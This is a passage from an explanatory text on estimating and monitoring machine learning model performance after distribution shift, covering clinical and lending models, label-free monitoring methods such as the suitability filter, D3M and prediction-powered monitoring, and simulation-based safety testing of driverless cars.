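Results by age group would also narrow the search. The site's error rate would be 11% if the rate for older patients were 18% instead of 12%, or if the rate for younger patients were 10% instead of 4%. The evaluator should look at how the site diagnoses and treats older patients in the first case, and younger patients in the second.

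The split also depends on the order of the calculation, and neither order is more correct. Suppose the site's error rate is 18% for older patients and 4% for younger ones. If the evaluator changes the age mix first, the mix accounts for 1.6 points, as before. If the evaluator changes the error rates first, the new rates account for 1.8 points and the age mix for the remaining 2.8.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the old and new error rates on a shared population, so they don't have to choose an order. If a kind of case makes up a share *p* of the old data and *q* of the new, its share of the shared population is proportional to *pq* / (*p* + *q*). Cases that are common in both places therefore count the most. In the example, 39% of the shared population is over 65.

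| Calculation | Points due to the age mix | Points due to changed error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Change the age mix first | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Change the error rates first | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Use the shared population | 2.25 | 2.35 |

When a model has many inputs, nobody can list every kind of case. Cai and colleagues instead train a second model to predict which site each case came from, and give more weight to cases whose site is hard to predict. This requires individual records with outcomes from both sites, though fewer from the new site than training a new model there would. An evaluator with only averages and an observed error rate has to use the simpler subtraction.

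The method further divides the effect of the mix of cases into the part due to hard cases that occur in the old data but are more common in the new setting, and the part due to cases that were rare or missing in the old data. This division helps a developer decide whether to collect new data.

Cai and colleagues tested this with models that predict from US census data whether a person has a job. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was right about 66% of the general population. The method attributed most of the drop in accuracy to kinds of people who were rare or missing in the training data, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. A second model, trained on data that included all ages but too many young people, was 69% accurate, and more of its drop came from kinds of people the training data did contain. Reweighting the existing data raised its accuracy to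 80%.

In a third experiment, the researchers left education out of the inputs. A model trained in West Virginia predicted correctly for 70% of people there but only 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed a substantial part of the drop to a changed relationship between the inputs and the outcome. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, it predicted correctly for 70% of people in Maryland. The apparent change had come largely from the missing variable, which a developer could add without collecting enough Maryland records to train a new model.

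The researchers had created this problem themselves, so they knew which variable to add. A developer facing a real drop in performance would have to guess which variable was missing, and it might not have been recorded.

### How common changed relationships are

Evidence from tables of records suggests that most shifts change the relationship between inputs and outcomes, not only the mix of cases, so published averages of the inputs may not predict performance well. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied natural shifts in five such datasets, using 86,000 model configurations. Changes in this relationship were the main problem in 80% of 169 pairs of training and target populations.

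Changed relationships also make it harder to choose between models. In the same research, models that did better on the original population tended to do better on the new one only when a changed mix was the main problem. When the relationship has changed strongly, the model that performs best on the original population may not be the best one for the new site.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* extends this work to 7,650 shifts between places, using three datasets about Americans' incomes, moves between homes and public health insurance. According to the paper, the original data may provide little information about the new population when the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes.

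The 80% figure applies to the datasets that Liu and colleagues chose and could be very different for hospitals. It also depends on which variables the records contain, as the education example shows.

Even so, an evaluator who matches only input averages should expect part of the change in performance to remain unexplained at many sites, and this part can be larger than the part the averages explain. Figures split by outcome reduce this problem because they contain information about the relationship between inputs and outcome. El-Hay and colleagues suggest using averages that are not split by outcome to study the effect of population structure alone. An evaluator could run the method both ways before the site tests the model, and a large gap between the two estimates would be a sign that this relationship has changed.

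### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

A model that does well on one measure of performance can do poorly on another. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used records of 580 lung cancer patients in China to fit a model that predicts radiation pneumonitis, a lung inflammation that radiotherapy can cause. They then tested the unchanged model on 100 patients at another centre, 25 of whom developed the condition.

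| Measure | Original patients | Second centre |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.708 | 0.718 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −1.043 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1.133 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.215 | 0.207 |

The calibration intercept is the amount to add to every patient's log-odds to make the predictions right on average. A value of −1.043 means the predicted odds were about 2.8 times too high, so a patient with a real risk of 25% would get a prediction of about 49%. Doctors who gave extra protection to everyone with a predicted risk above 40% would be treating patients whose real risk was as low as 19%.

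This error does not change the AUROC, because subtracting the same amount from every patient's log-odds does not change their order. The Brier score improved slightly, but only because fewer patients at the second centre had the condition. A rule that gave every patient there a 25% risk would have scored 0.188, better than the model's 0.207.

Chen and colleagues attribute the overestimate to the lower rate of pneumonitis at the second centre and suggest correcting the intercept there. But the rate was 25% instead of 31%, a difference of about 0.28 in the log-odds, which is only roughly a quarter of the shift in the intercept.

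The model may already have overestimated the risk for the original patients. Assigning them all the average risk would have given a Brier score of 0.213, slightly better than the model's 0.215, which should not happen if predictions match observed frequencies. The study also updated an older formula that uses only the average radiation dose to the lungs. For a patient with the average dose, the updated formula gives a risk of 47%, but only 31% of the original patients developed the condition. Part of the apparent failure at the second centre may therefore come from a problem that already existed at the first.

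There is also limited evidence that the model ranks patients as well at the second centre as at the original one. The second centre had only 25 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC runs from 0.576 to 0.831, so the model could be considerably worse there.

A model can have a low AUROC at a new site even when its predicted probabilities are correct. Suppose a model predicts risk correctly from age alone, and a new clinic treats only 70-year-olds. Every patient gets the same, correct probability, so the model cannot rank them and its AUROC is 0.5.

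An evaluator who has only published figures should estimate ranking and calibration separately. A simple way to check calibration is to weight the available patients so that their average inputs match the site's, without using the site's outcome rate. The evaluator then compares the weighted average of the model's predicted probabilities with the published outcome rate. If the model predicts 49% on average and the site reports 25%, the evaluator knows that something is wrong before anyone at the site uses the model.

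## Estimating performance before outcomes are known

When a model is in use, its inputs are available immediately, but the outcomes it predicts may not be known for months. A lender sees an application long before it learns whether the borrower repaid, and a bank may confirm a fraud only after a customer complains. Meanwhile, the model could perform badly without anyone noticing. Several methods estimate its performance from the new inputs and its own predictions, and most of them need no new outcomes.

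### Averaging the model's confidence

The simplest method uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives that its prediction is right. If confidence is calibrated, predictions made with a confidence of 0.95 are right about 95% of the time, and the expected accuracy is the mean confidence. Suppose a lender's calibrated model makes predictions for 1,000 applications, 600 with a confidence of 0.95 and 400 with 0.70. It should be right about 600 × 0.95 + 400 × 0.70 = 850 times (85%). Chance would usually move the actual accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

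The estimate also changes when the mix of cases changes. If only 400 applications next month have a confidence of 0.95 and 600 have a confidence of 0.70, the estimate falls to 80%.

But calibration on average may not be enough. Suppose half of the 400 less certain applicants are employees, for whom the model is right 80% of the time, and half are self-employed, for whom it is right 60% of the time. A confidence of 0.70 is correct for the two groups together. If all 400 were self-employed, the model's accuracy over the 1,000 applications would be 81%, but its mean confidence would still be 85%. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) suggests multicalibration, which makes the probabilities accurate within each of many groups. It helps when the new population consists of groups that are in the old data.

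The estimate is less accurate when the relationship between applications and defaults changes. In a recession, the model might be right about only 85% of the applicants it is most confident about and 55% of the others, so its accuracy would be 73%. If the applications look the same as before, the model's confidence doesn't change and the estimate stays at 85%, so the lender would have no warning until the loans began to default.

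The same problem explains why, in the two-hospital example, an evaluator who had only the second hospital's inputs estimated an error rate of 8% instead of 15%.

### Why every method needs an assumption

A more sophisticated calculation cannot remove this problem. The lender could receive the same 1,000 applications in two different futures. In one, borrowers behave as before and the model predicts 85% of outcomes correctly. In the other, every borrower does the opposite, defaulting instead of repaying or repaying instead of defaulting, so the model predicts 15% correctly.

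The old records and the new applications are identical in both futures, so any method has to give the same estimate in both. An estimate of 85% would be wrong by 70 points in the second future, and an estimate of 50% would be wrong by 35 points in each. The evaluator can rule out the second future only by making an assumption about the shift, such as that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has not changed.

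Even that assumption is not enough unless the old and new cases overlap. Pouget and colleagues likewise say that calibration on new data is impossible without specific assumptions about how those data differ from the old. Relationships often change in tables of records, so an evaluator in medicine or lending should treat a reassuring estimate with caution.

### The suitability filter

Mean confidence gives an estimate of accuracy but does not measure how much of a fall could be due to chance. The suitability filter tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than a margin that the evaluator sets. It needs the finished model, two separate sets of labelled cases from the original population, and unlabelled cases from the new one.

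For each prediction, the filter calculates 12 signals of the model's certainty, such as its highest probability and the gap between its top two answers. It fits a logistic regression on the first labelled set to predict from these signals whether the model is right. It then averages the predicted correctness over the second labelled set and over the new cases, and uses a standard statistical test to compare the two averages.

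The test starts by assuming that accuracy has fallen by more than the margin. If the data contradict this strongly enough, the filter returns "suitable". Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", which can mean either that the model has become worse or that there are too few cases to tell.

Suppose the predicted correctness is 0.95 for 600 of the 1,000 old cases and 0.70 for the other 400, as in the lending example. With 1,000 new cases, a margin of three points and a 5% significance level, the filter returns "suitable" if the estimated fall is less than about 2.1 points. With 100 new cases, the threshold is about 0.9 points. In the recession, the estimated fall would be zero, so the filter would return "suitable" even though accuracy had fallen by 12 points.

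Pouget and colleagues prove that the filter wrongly returns "suitable" no more often than the significance level allows, provided the evaluator knows the error in the predicted correctness for both populations. The evaluator uses these errors to correct the margin. If the predictions are one point too high on the old data and four points too high on the new, a margin of five points becomes 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 points. But measuring the error on the new data requires some outcomes from the new setting, and the guarantee does not hold without them. The researchers recommend periodically collecting a small labelled sample.

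They did not make this correction in their own experiments, which makes the results more relevant to an evaluator who has no new outcomes. The largest set of experiments used satellite images of land use from different places and periods, with a margin of zero. Accuracy fell by more than three points in about 8,400 of the nearly 29,000 comparisons, and the filter never returned "suitable" in those cases. It made a few mistakes when the fall was smaller. When accuracy had risen by more than three points, it returned "suitable" over 80% of the time.

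These results are strong, but the comparisons reused 46 batches of new images and three versions of one model, so they provide much less independent evidence than 29,000 separate tests would. Changed relationships are also less common in images than in hospital or loan records. The filter assesses average accuracy, so it could miss a failure that affects only a small group of patients.

### Disagreement among plausible models

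Many different models can fit the same old data about equally well. Two loan models might agree about employees but disagree about self-employed borrowers, if the training data contained few of them. When such models begin to disagree more often on new cases, the old data no longer settle what the right prediction is. D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, uses this as a warning sign. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe three steps:

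1. The developer trains a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible predictions for each case.
2. On a batch of held-out cases from the original population, D3M draws many sets of predictions from this range. It records the highest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the model's usual predictions, then repeats this for many batches.
3. D3M does the same for each batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement exceeds, for example, 90% of the values from the original population.

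D3M doesn't need outcomes for the held-out or new cases, and the hospital doesn't have to keep the training data after step 2, which helps protect patients' privacy. But the developer has to build the model this way from the start, so a hospital could not simply add D3M to a product it had bought.

The researchers prove guarantees for an idealised version that searches every model with a low enough error on the old data. When a shift does no harm, its false-alarm rate exceeds the chosen rate by at most a small amount, which shrinks exponentially as the training data grow. When a shift is harmful, the number of new cases needed to detect it is roughly proportional to

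1 / (ξ − 2ε)².

ε is the model's error rate on the old data, and ξ is the largest increase in disagreement between the model and any plausible alternative. If ε is 5%, an increase of 30 percentage points requires a quarter as many cases as one of 20 points.

The proof assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Even then, the method can fail if the alternatives disagree with the model as much on the old data as on the new. More cases do not help then, though a more accurate original model might. The practical version draws a limited number of predictions instead of searching every model, so the guarantees apply to it only approximately.

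The table shows how often D3M detected shifts that were known to reduce performance, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. Detectron, an earlier method, also measures disagreement, but it needs the training data and has to retrain models during monitoring.

| Data | D3M, 10 new cases | D3M, 20 new cases | D3M, 50 new cases | Detectron, 50 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% |
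| Newly collected everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% |
| Lymph node images from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% |

D3M was least reliable on the heart disease records, the only table of patient data among the three datasets. With 50 cases, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across repetitions, so in some of them it missed the shift most of the time.

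Nguyen and colleagues also monitored a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. They trained it on records from before 2018 and applied it to each later half-year. Its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the new data, performance fell clearly and D3M detected the change. Every other method they tried also detected it, including those that only test for a change in the inputs.

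A 10% false-alarm rate applies to each batch, so a hospital that checked a new batch every week would expect about five false alarms a year even if nothing changed.

### Combining a few outcomes with many predictions

Prediction-powered risk monitoring limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. It needs some true outcomes at every step, but it also uses the cases without outcomes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the missing outcomes and then correct for its mistakes:

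estimated loss = average guessed loss on unlabelled cases + average of (true loss − guessed loss) on labelled cases.

Suppose the guesses imply an error rate of 12% on 1,000 unlabelled cases. Experts label 50 other cases and find an error rate of 20%, while the guesses implied 14% for the same 50. The guesses were six percentage points too low on these cases, so the corrected estimate for the 1,000 cases is 12% + 6% = 18%.

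This estimate is right on average however poor the second model is, because the correction removes that model's bias. A better second model makes the estimate more precise. The full method multiplies the guessed losses by a number η, which it sets from earlier data. If the guesses are uninformative, η is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the labelled cases. With one labelled case for every 15 unlabelled ones, guessed losses with a correlation of 0.75 to the true losses would roughly halve the variance, compared with using the labelled cases alone.

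The monitor calculates a lower limit for the model's average loss since release and an upper limit for its original loss. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a set tolerance. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, without assuming a particular kind of shift. The method can therefore detect a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

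The proof requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of current cases. A lender's first outcomes come from borrowers who default quickly, so using them would make the model look much worse or better than it is. The lender can't hire an expert to label a random sample instead, because no one can know today whether a new borrower will repay in two years. The method suits tasks such as reading scans, where a doctor can label a random sample soon after the model makes its predictions.

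In one experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to photographs and provided one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The model's average loss passed the limit at step 600. A monitor that used only the labelled images raised an alarm at about step 800, and the new method raised one at about step 760. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm. In a second experiment, on a question-answering language model, the loss passed the limit at step 280. The labelled-only monitor raised an alarm at about step 530, and the new method at about step 500.

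The method therefore shortened the delay by 20% in the first experiment and 12% in the second, which is useful but modest. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in the photograph experiment. A hospital that wanted a lower chance of a false alarm would have to wait longer for a true one.

Averaging the error rate over the whole period since release adds to the delay, because earlier good results can mask a recent rise in errors. If a model has an error rate of 5% for 1,000 steps and then 15%, the average takes another 1,000 steps to reach 10%.

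### Reproducing each fault on old records

None of these three methods identifies what went wrong. Leest and colleagues' counterfactual model testing distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the model's inputs. Their earlier example showed that such faults can make reweighting inaccurate.

The method uses old records with known outcomes, new records without outcomes, and software logs. The logs might show that the system failed to find the customer profile for 30% of users, or that its activity figures are a week old. The evaluator reproduces each fault in the old records, for example by removing the profile from a random 30% of them and filling the gaps as the real system does. The evaluator then reweights the old records to match the new population, using only variables that the faults did not affect, and scores the model against the known outcomes.

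To estimate the benefit of a repair, the evaluator repeats the test with one fault removed. If estimated accuracy is 81% with all the faults and 86% without one of them, repairing that fault should raise accuracy by five percentage points.

Leest and colleagues added faults to 12 public datasets, to records from a music streaming service and to records of resolved loans. The table shows the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data.

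| What the evaluator reproduces | 12 public datasets | Streaming customers | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, assuming no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| The fault only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| The population change only | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Both | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both generally gave the most accurate estimates here, although assuming no change was slightly better for the loans' F1 score. The estimates of repair gains were also useful. For missing data in the loan records, the estimated gain in accuracy was off by an average of 0.8 points, compared with 2.6 points when assuming that repairs would gain nothing.

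A 12-week example with the streaming service shows how a company could use the results to avoid wasting effort on the most conspicuous fault. The researchers introduced five faults, and outcomes took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, the system failed to find many customers' profiles, but repairing this would have improved performance only a little. Correcting a list of payment types would have improved it the most. In week 12, updating the old activity figures would have lowered the F1 score.

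In the same example, the estimate missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers who cancelled almost doubled. The fall also occurred without the added faults. Its cause is unknown, though a changed relationship is one possible explanation. The company would have learned of the problem from actual outcomes more than a month later.

The method has no statistical guarantee, and the main experiments assumed that engineers had correctly identified every fault. The errors grew when the researchers left some of four simultaneous faults unidentified. They have not yet tested the method on real faults in a working system.

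### Acting before or after a decision

Only the model's confidence can be used to protect an individual case. For example, a lender can send an application to a member of staff before deciding if the model's confidence is 0.70. The other methods assess batches of cases, so whether their results arrive in time depends on how long the decision can wait.

The suitability filter can run before a hospital uses a model, if the hospital supplies a representative sample of its patients' records. D3M can check a batch before anyone acts on the predictions, but an emergency department cannot delay a patient's care until 49 others have arrived, so for urgent decisions an alarm protects only later patients. The streaming model scores subscriptions a week before they expire, which leaves time for counterfactual tests before the company contacts any customers.

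Prediction-powered monitoring mostly raises the alarm after a model has crossed the limit. In the photograph experiment, the model processed about 2,560 images between crossing the limit and the alarm.

| Method | Outcomes needed from the new setting | Control of errors | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | None | None | Changed relationships, and groups for which confidence is wrong |
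| Suitability filter | None to run it, some to check its calibration | Limits false reassurance if the calibration errors are known | Changed relationships and failures in small groups |
| D3M | None | Limits false alarms in each batch | Changed relationships, and mistakes that all plausible models share |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | A random sample at every step | Limits the chance of any false alarm | Recent failures after a long good record, and failures in small groups |
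| Counterfactual model testing | None | None | Changed relationships and unidentified faults |

### The case for statistical tests in clinical monitoring

Hospitals often check models only occasionally and by hand. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. They argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with statistical tests that have stated error rates and that a regulator can reproduce.

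Dolin and colleagues propose separate tests for a change in the data and for a fall in performance, because many changes do no harm. If performance has fallen, the hospital looks for the patients most affected. They prefer this approach to a model that continually updates itself, since such a model needs frequent data on outcomes and gives regulators no fixed version to examine.

A test that uses only inputs can keep its false-alarm rate at the chosen level and still never detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. The hospital therefore needs some outcomes even when the inputs look stable. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of outcomes is an unsolved problem. They suggest labeling the most informative cases or using early substitutes, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, but a substitute may become less reliable over time.

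Their performance test assumes that performance has not fallen by more than the tolerated amount until the data show otherwise, so a hospital with few outcomes will usually keep using the model. The suitability filter starts from the opposite assumption, which is safer in that situation because too little evidence leads to a result of "inconclusive" instead of no warning.

Detecting a fall in accuracy can require many new outcomes. If a model's original accuracy was 85%, a test at the 5% level needs about 340 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%. If the hospital tolerates a fall of two points, the test must show that accuracy is below 83%, which takes about 1,000 outcomes. Doctors who reviewed ten randomly chosen cases a week would need almost two years to collect that many.

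## Simulating road situations that recorded data do not contain

A hospital that reviews ten cases a week will eventually learn how often its model is right, but a company that tests driverless cars may drive for years without a fatal crash. Its records may therefore contain none of the events that matter most. Its ordinary recordings also show only how other people reacted to what the test vehicle did that day, not how they would react to a new version of the driving software, which will behave differently.

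### Why reweighting old drives fails

The simplest way to reuse a recorded drive is to replay it. The new software controls the test vehicle, and all other road users repeat their recorded movements. Suppose the vehicle and a car 20 metres behind it are both travelling at 20 metres per second. Nobody braked in the recording, but the new software detects a child near the kerb and slows the vehicle by 5 metres per second each second. The car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the vehicle after about 2.8 seconds. A real driver would probably have braked, so the crash is weak evidence that the software is unsafe.

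Replay can also hide a danger. A pedestrian may have waited at the kerb because the car, driven by the old software, was approaching quickly. If the new software slows the car, a real pedestrian might step out, but the pedestrian in the replay will still wait.

Reweighting cannot correct this, because driving software usually does the same thing in the same situation, so the records contain almost no examples of the new actions. An evaluator can score a diagnostic model on old records without this problem, because the diagnosis cannot change a blood result that the laboratory has already reported.

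The shortage of recorded crashes is just as serious. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ten million miles of driving would involve 0.11 deaths on average, so the recordings would probably contain no fatal crashes to reweight.

### The mileage needed to show that a fleet is safe

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. If deaths occur at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is exp(−*rn*). To show with 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate is no higher than *r*, this chance must be at most 5%, so

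*n* = −ln 0.05 / *r* = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. If anyone died during the test, the fleet would need to drive further. The table extends the same calculation, using the Poisson distribution for the number of deaths.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
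| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 965 million |

Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance, and a fleet that was 20% safer would cause about 44. The difference, about 11 when calculated from unrounded figures, is about 1.645 standard deviations of the fleet's count, which is just enough for 95% confidence. But a fleet that was 20% safer would meet that threshold only about half the time, because chance could easily add a few deaths.

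*Automated Driving System Safety* criticises estimates by the carmaker Volvo, the driving-technology company Mobileye and RAND for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. This objection matters little for a calculation involving 44 deaths. It also does not apply to RAND's figure of 275 million miles, which RAND calculated with the binomial distribution, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*.

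Operators have since driven far enough to compare their rates of some kinds of crash with those of human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, made this comparison over 7.14 million driverless miles up to October 2023. A fleet as dangerous as the average American driver would have a 93% chance of no deaths over that distance, so the data were too few to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo's researchers later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and reported about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Even over that distance, a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have had a 54% chance of no deaths.

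Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can gather evidence about them sooner. The United States had 77 traffic injuries per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and a fleet could show that it was no worse by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury. But fewer injuries imply fewer deaths only if automated vehicles fail in roughly the same ways as people. A car that avoids nearly every minor collision might still drive at full speed into a hazard its software does not recognise.

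The comparison also depends on matching the roads, since a city fleet may never use the rural highways where many people die. Results from several years also combine many software versions, and the newest may have driven only a small part of the total distance.

Crash reports alone are even harder to interpret. *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, counts 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems from June to December 2025. The count does not include the distance driven, so calculating a crash rate requires other data. NHTSA uses such reports to decide what to investigate, and its follow-up contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls by July 2026.

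### How a simulation test works

A simulator can let other road users respond to the new software, and can create situations that no test vehicle has met. A typical test has four steps:

1. Engineers fit a model of other road users to recorded driving. Given everyone's position and speed, this traffic model assigns a probability to each thing that a driver, cyclist or pedestrian might do next.
2. The simulator generates a scenario by choosing a road, the weather, and the starting positions and speeds of everyone involved. It draws these at random, according to how often they occur in real traffic.
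3. The driving software controls a simulated vehicle. Many times a second, the simulator works out what the sensors would detect, the software steers or brakes, and the other road users respond.
4. The evaluator scores the run. The score may be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, or the shortest time to collision. Two cars that are 20 metres apart and closing at 10 metres per second have a time to collision of 2 seconds.

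The share of runs that end in a crash estimates the crash rate for the simulated scenarios. To convert it into a rate per mile, the evaluator needs to know how often those scenarios occur per mile of real driving.

Some simulators leave out the sensors and give the software a list of nearby objects. These runs are cheaper, but they cannot show whether the cameras would have missed a pedestrian. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes testing a single machine learning model from testing the whole system where people will use it. It describes methods for testing the whole system as largely undeveloped.

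### Making rare crashes common

Suppose a crash occurs in 1 run in 100,000. If *p* is this probability and *n* is the number of runs, the typical error of the estimated crash rate, as a share of the true rate, is

√[(1 − *p*) / (*np*)].

Estimating the probability of a crash with a relative error of 10% requires about 10 million simulated runs, of which about 100 end in a crash. Nearly all the computing time is spent simulating uneventful driving.

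Rare-event sampling changes the traffic so that crashes happen more often, then corrects for the change by weighting each run. The weight is the run's probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the altered traffic. Suppose a crash occurs in 1 in 100,000 runs in ordinary traffic and 1 in 10 in the altered traffic. If all crashes have equal weights, each crash has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001. Estimating the crash rate with a relative error of 10% then takes only 900 runs. About 90 of them end in a crash, and their weights add up to about 0.009. Dividing this by 900 gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

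In practice the weights are rarely equal. The last row of the table shows what happens if their standard deviation among the crashes is three times their average.

| Traffic in the simulator | Runs that end in a crash | Weights of the crashes | Runs needed for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in 100,000 | All 1 | 10 million |
| Altered | 1 in 10 | All equal | 900 |
| Altered | 1 in 10 | Very uneven | 9,900 |

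A sampler can also miss a kind of crash altogether. If it creates only rear-end collisions, and half of all crashes happen when another car turns across the vehicle's path, the estimate will be half the true rate. The calculated error could still be only 10%, because the runs include none of the turning crashes.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) used rare-event simulation to test a complete driving system on a simulated highway. They trained models of other drivers on recorded traffic. Their sampler, based on the cross-entropy method, starts with ordinary traffic and finds the runs with the shortest times to collision. It then makes the conditions of those runs more likely and repeats until dangerous runs are common. The method needed 2 to 20 times fewer runs than plain simulation.

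The weights are harder to control on a long drive, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights for every moment at which the sampler altered the traffic. Suppose drivers brake suddenly at 1 moment in 1,000, and a sampler raises this to 1 in 2. Altering one moment in each run reduces the effective sample size to about half the number of runs, and altering ten reduces it to about a thousandth.

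Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*. Their simulated drivers behave normally most of the time, and the sampler changes their behaviour only at critical moments, when another driver's mistake could lead to a crash. All other moments have an importance weight of exactly 1. A neural network learns how likely each dangerous manoeuvre should be at critical moments. The researchers removed uneventful moments from its training data because these contain almost no information about crashes.

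In one study, researchers tested a real automated car on highway and urban tracks while its software responded to simulated traffic. They report that their method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

These speed-ups depend on how rare the crash is, so they do not show that the 2023 method is thousands of times better than the one from 2018. If a crash occurred in 1 run in 100, plain simulation would need 9,900 runs for a 10% relative error. A sampler that needed 900 runs would then be only 11 times faster, compared with 11,000 times in the earlier example.

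### Learned world models

Engineers used to build most simulated streets by hand or reconstruct them from recorded drives. A learned world model is a neural network that generates what a vehicle's sensors would detect next, given what the vehicle does. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve presented in 2025, generates video from several cameras at once and lets engineers specify the weather, the road layout and the positions of other road users. In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model based on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model generates camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

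Such a model could simulate a flooded road like the one in San Antonio, which may reveal that the software fails to recognise deep water, or recognises it but drives on. However, if the training data contain few examples of flooded roads, the model may generate water that looks right but does not slow the car or reflect laser light as real water would.

A generated scene also has no reliable probability. In rare-event sampling, the evaluator divides a run's probability under ordinary conditions by its probability under the altered ones, and both are hard to calculate for a video that an engineer requested in words. World models are therefore more useful at present for finding faults than for estimating crash rates. An evaluator could combine the two methods by drawing the traffic from a model with known probabilities and using the world model only to produce the images.

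### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way in which a system can fail. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test software that prevents aircraft from colliding. At each step, a search program chooses disturbances, such as a pedestrian's change of direction or an error in a sensor reading. Among all runs that end in a failure, it looks for the one that maximises

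log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂) + … + log *p*(*x*ₜ),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of each disturbance. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search favours failures that need few unlikely events. A program that learns by trial and error usually does the searching. It earns a reward for causing a failure and loses points for each improbable disturbance.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing and compared two programs that search for failures. The program with a neural network found failures that were more likely to occur, and it needed fewer simulation runs.

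The probability of the single most likely failure, which the search looks for, can be much lower than the overall failure rate. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian if two disturbances occur, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so the sequence has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Another kind of crash needs five disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 10, so each such sequence has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If 1,000 different sequences lead to the second kind of crash, their total probability is 1 in 100, which makes it 100 times as common as the first. The search would still report the first, because it compares individual sequences.

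Repairing only that fault would barely reduce the number of crashes. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety, because the program may have stopped too early or may not control the disturbance that would cause a crash.

Some of the failures will also be unavoidable. For example, no driver could stop in time if a pedestrian jumped in front of the car from one metre away. The evaluator can remove such cases by checking whether a competent human driver would have avoided the crash. The remaining failures are good candidates for track tests, and they can serve as starting points for a rare-event sampler, which might otherwise miss them.

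### Whether simulated results hold on real roads

A developer can first check whether the simulator reproduces a real drive. Engineers have found that driving software sometimes behaves differently when they rerun a recorded drive without changing anything. Until they remove such differences, they cannot tell whether a changed result comes from the new scenario or from the simulator.

*Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a more systematic check on the simulation tools that Volvo Cars uses to verify safety requirements. The researchers choose a representative set of scenarios and run them on a test track. They then adjust the simulated scenarios to match the automated car's set speed and the other vehicles' paths on the track, and measure how closely the car's behaviour in simulation agrees with its behaviour on the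 track.

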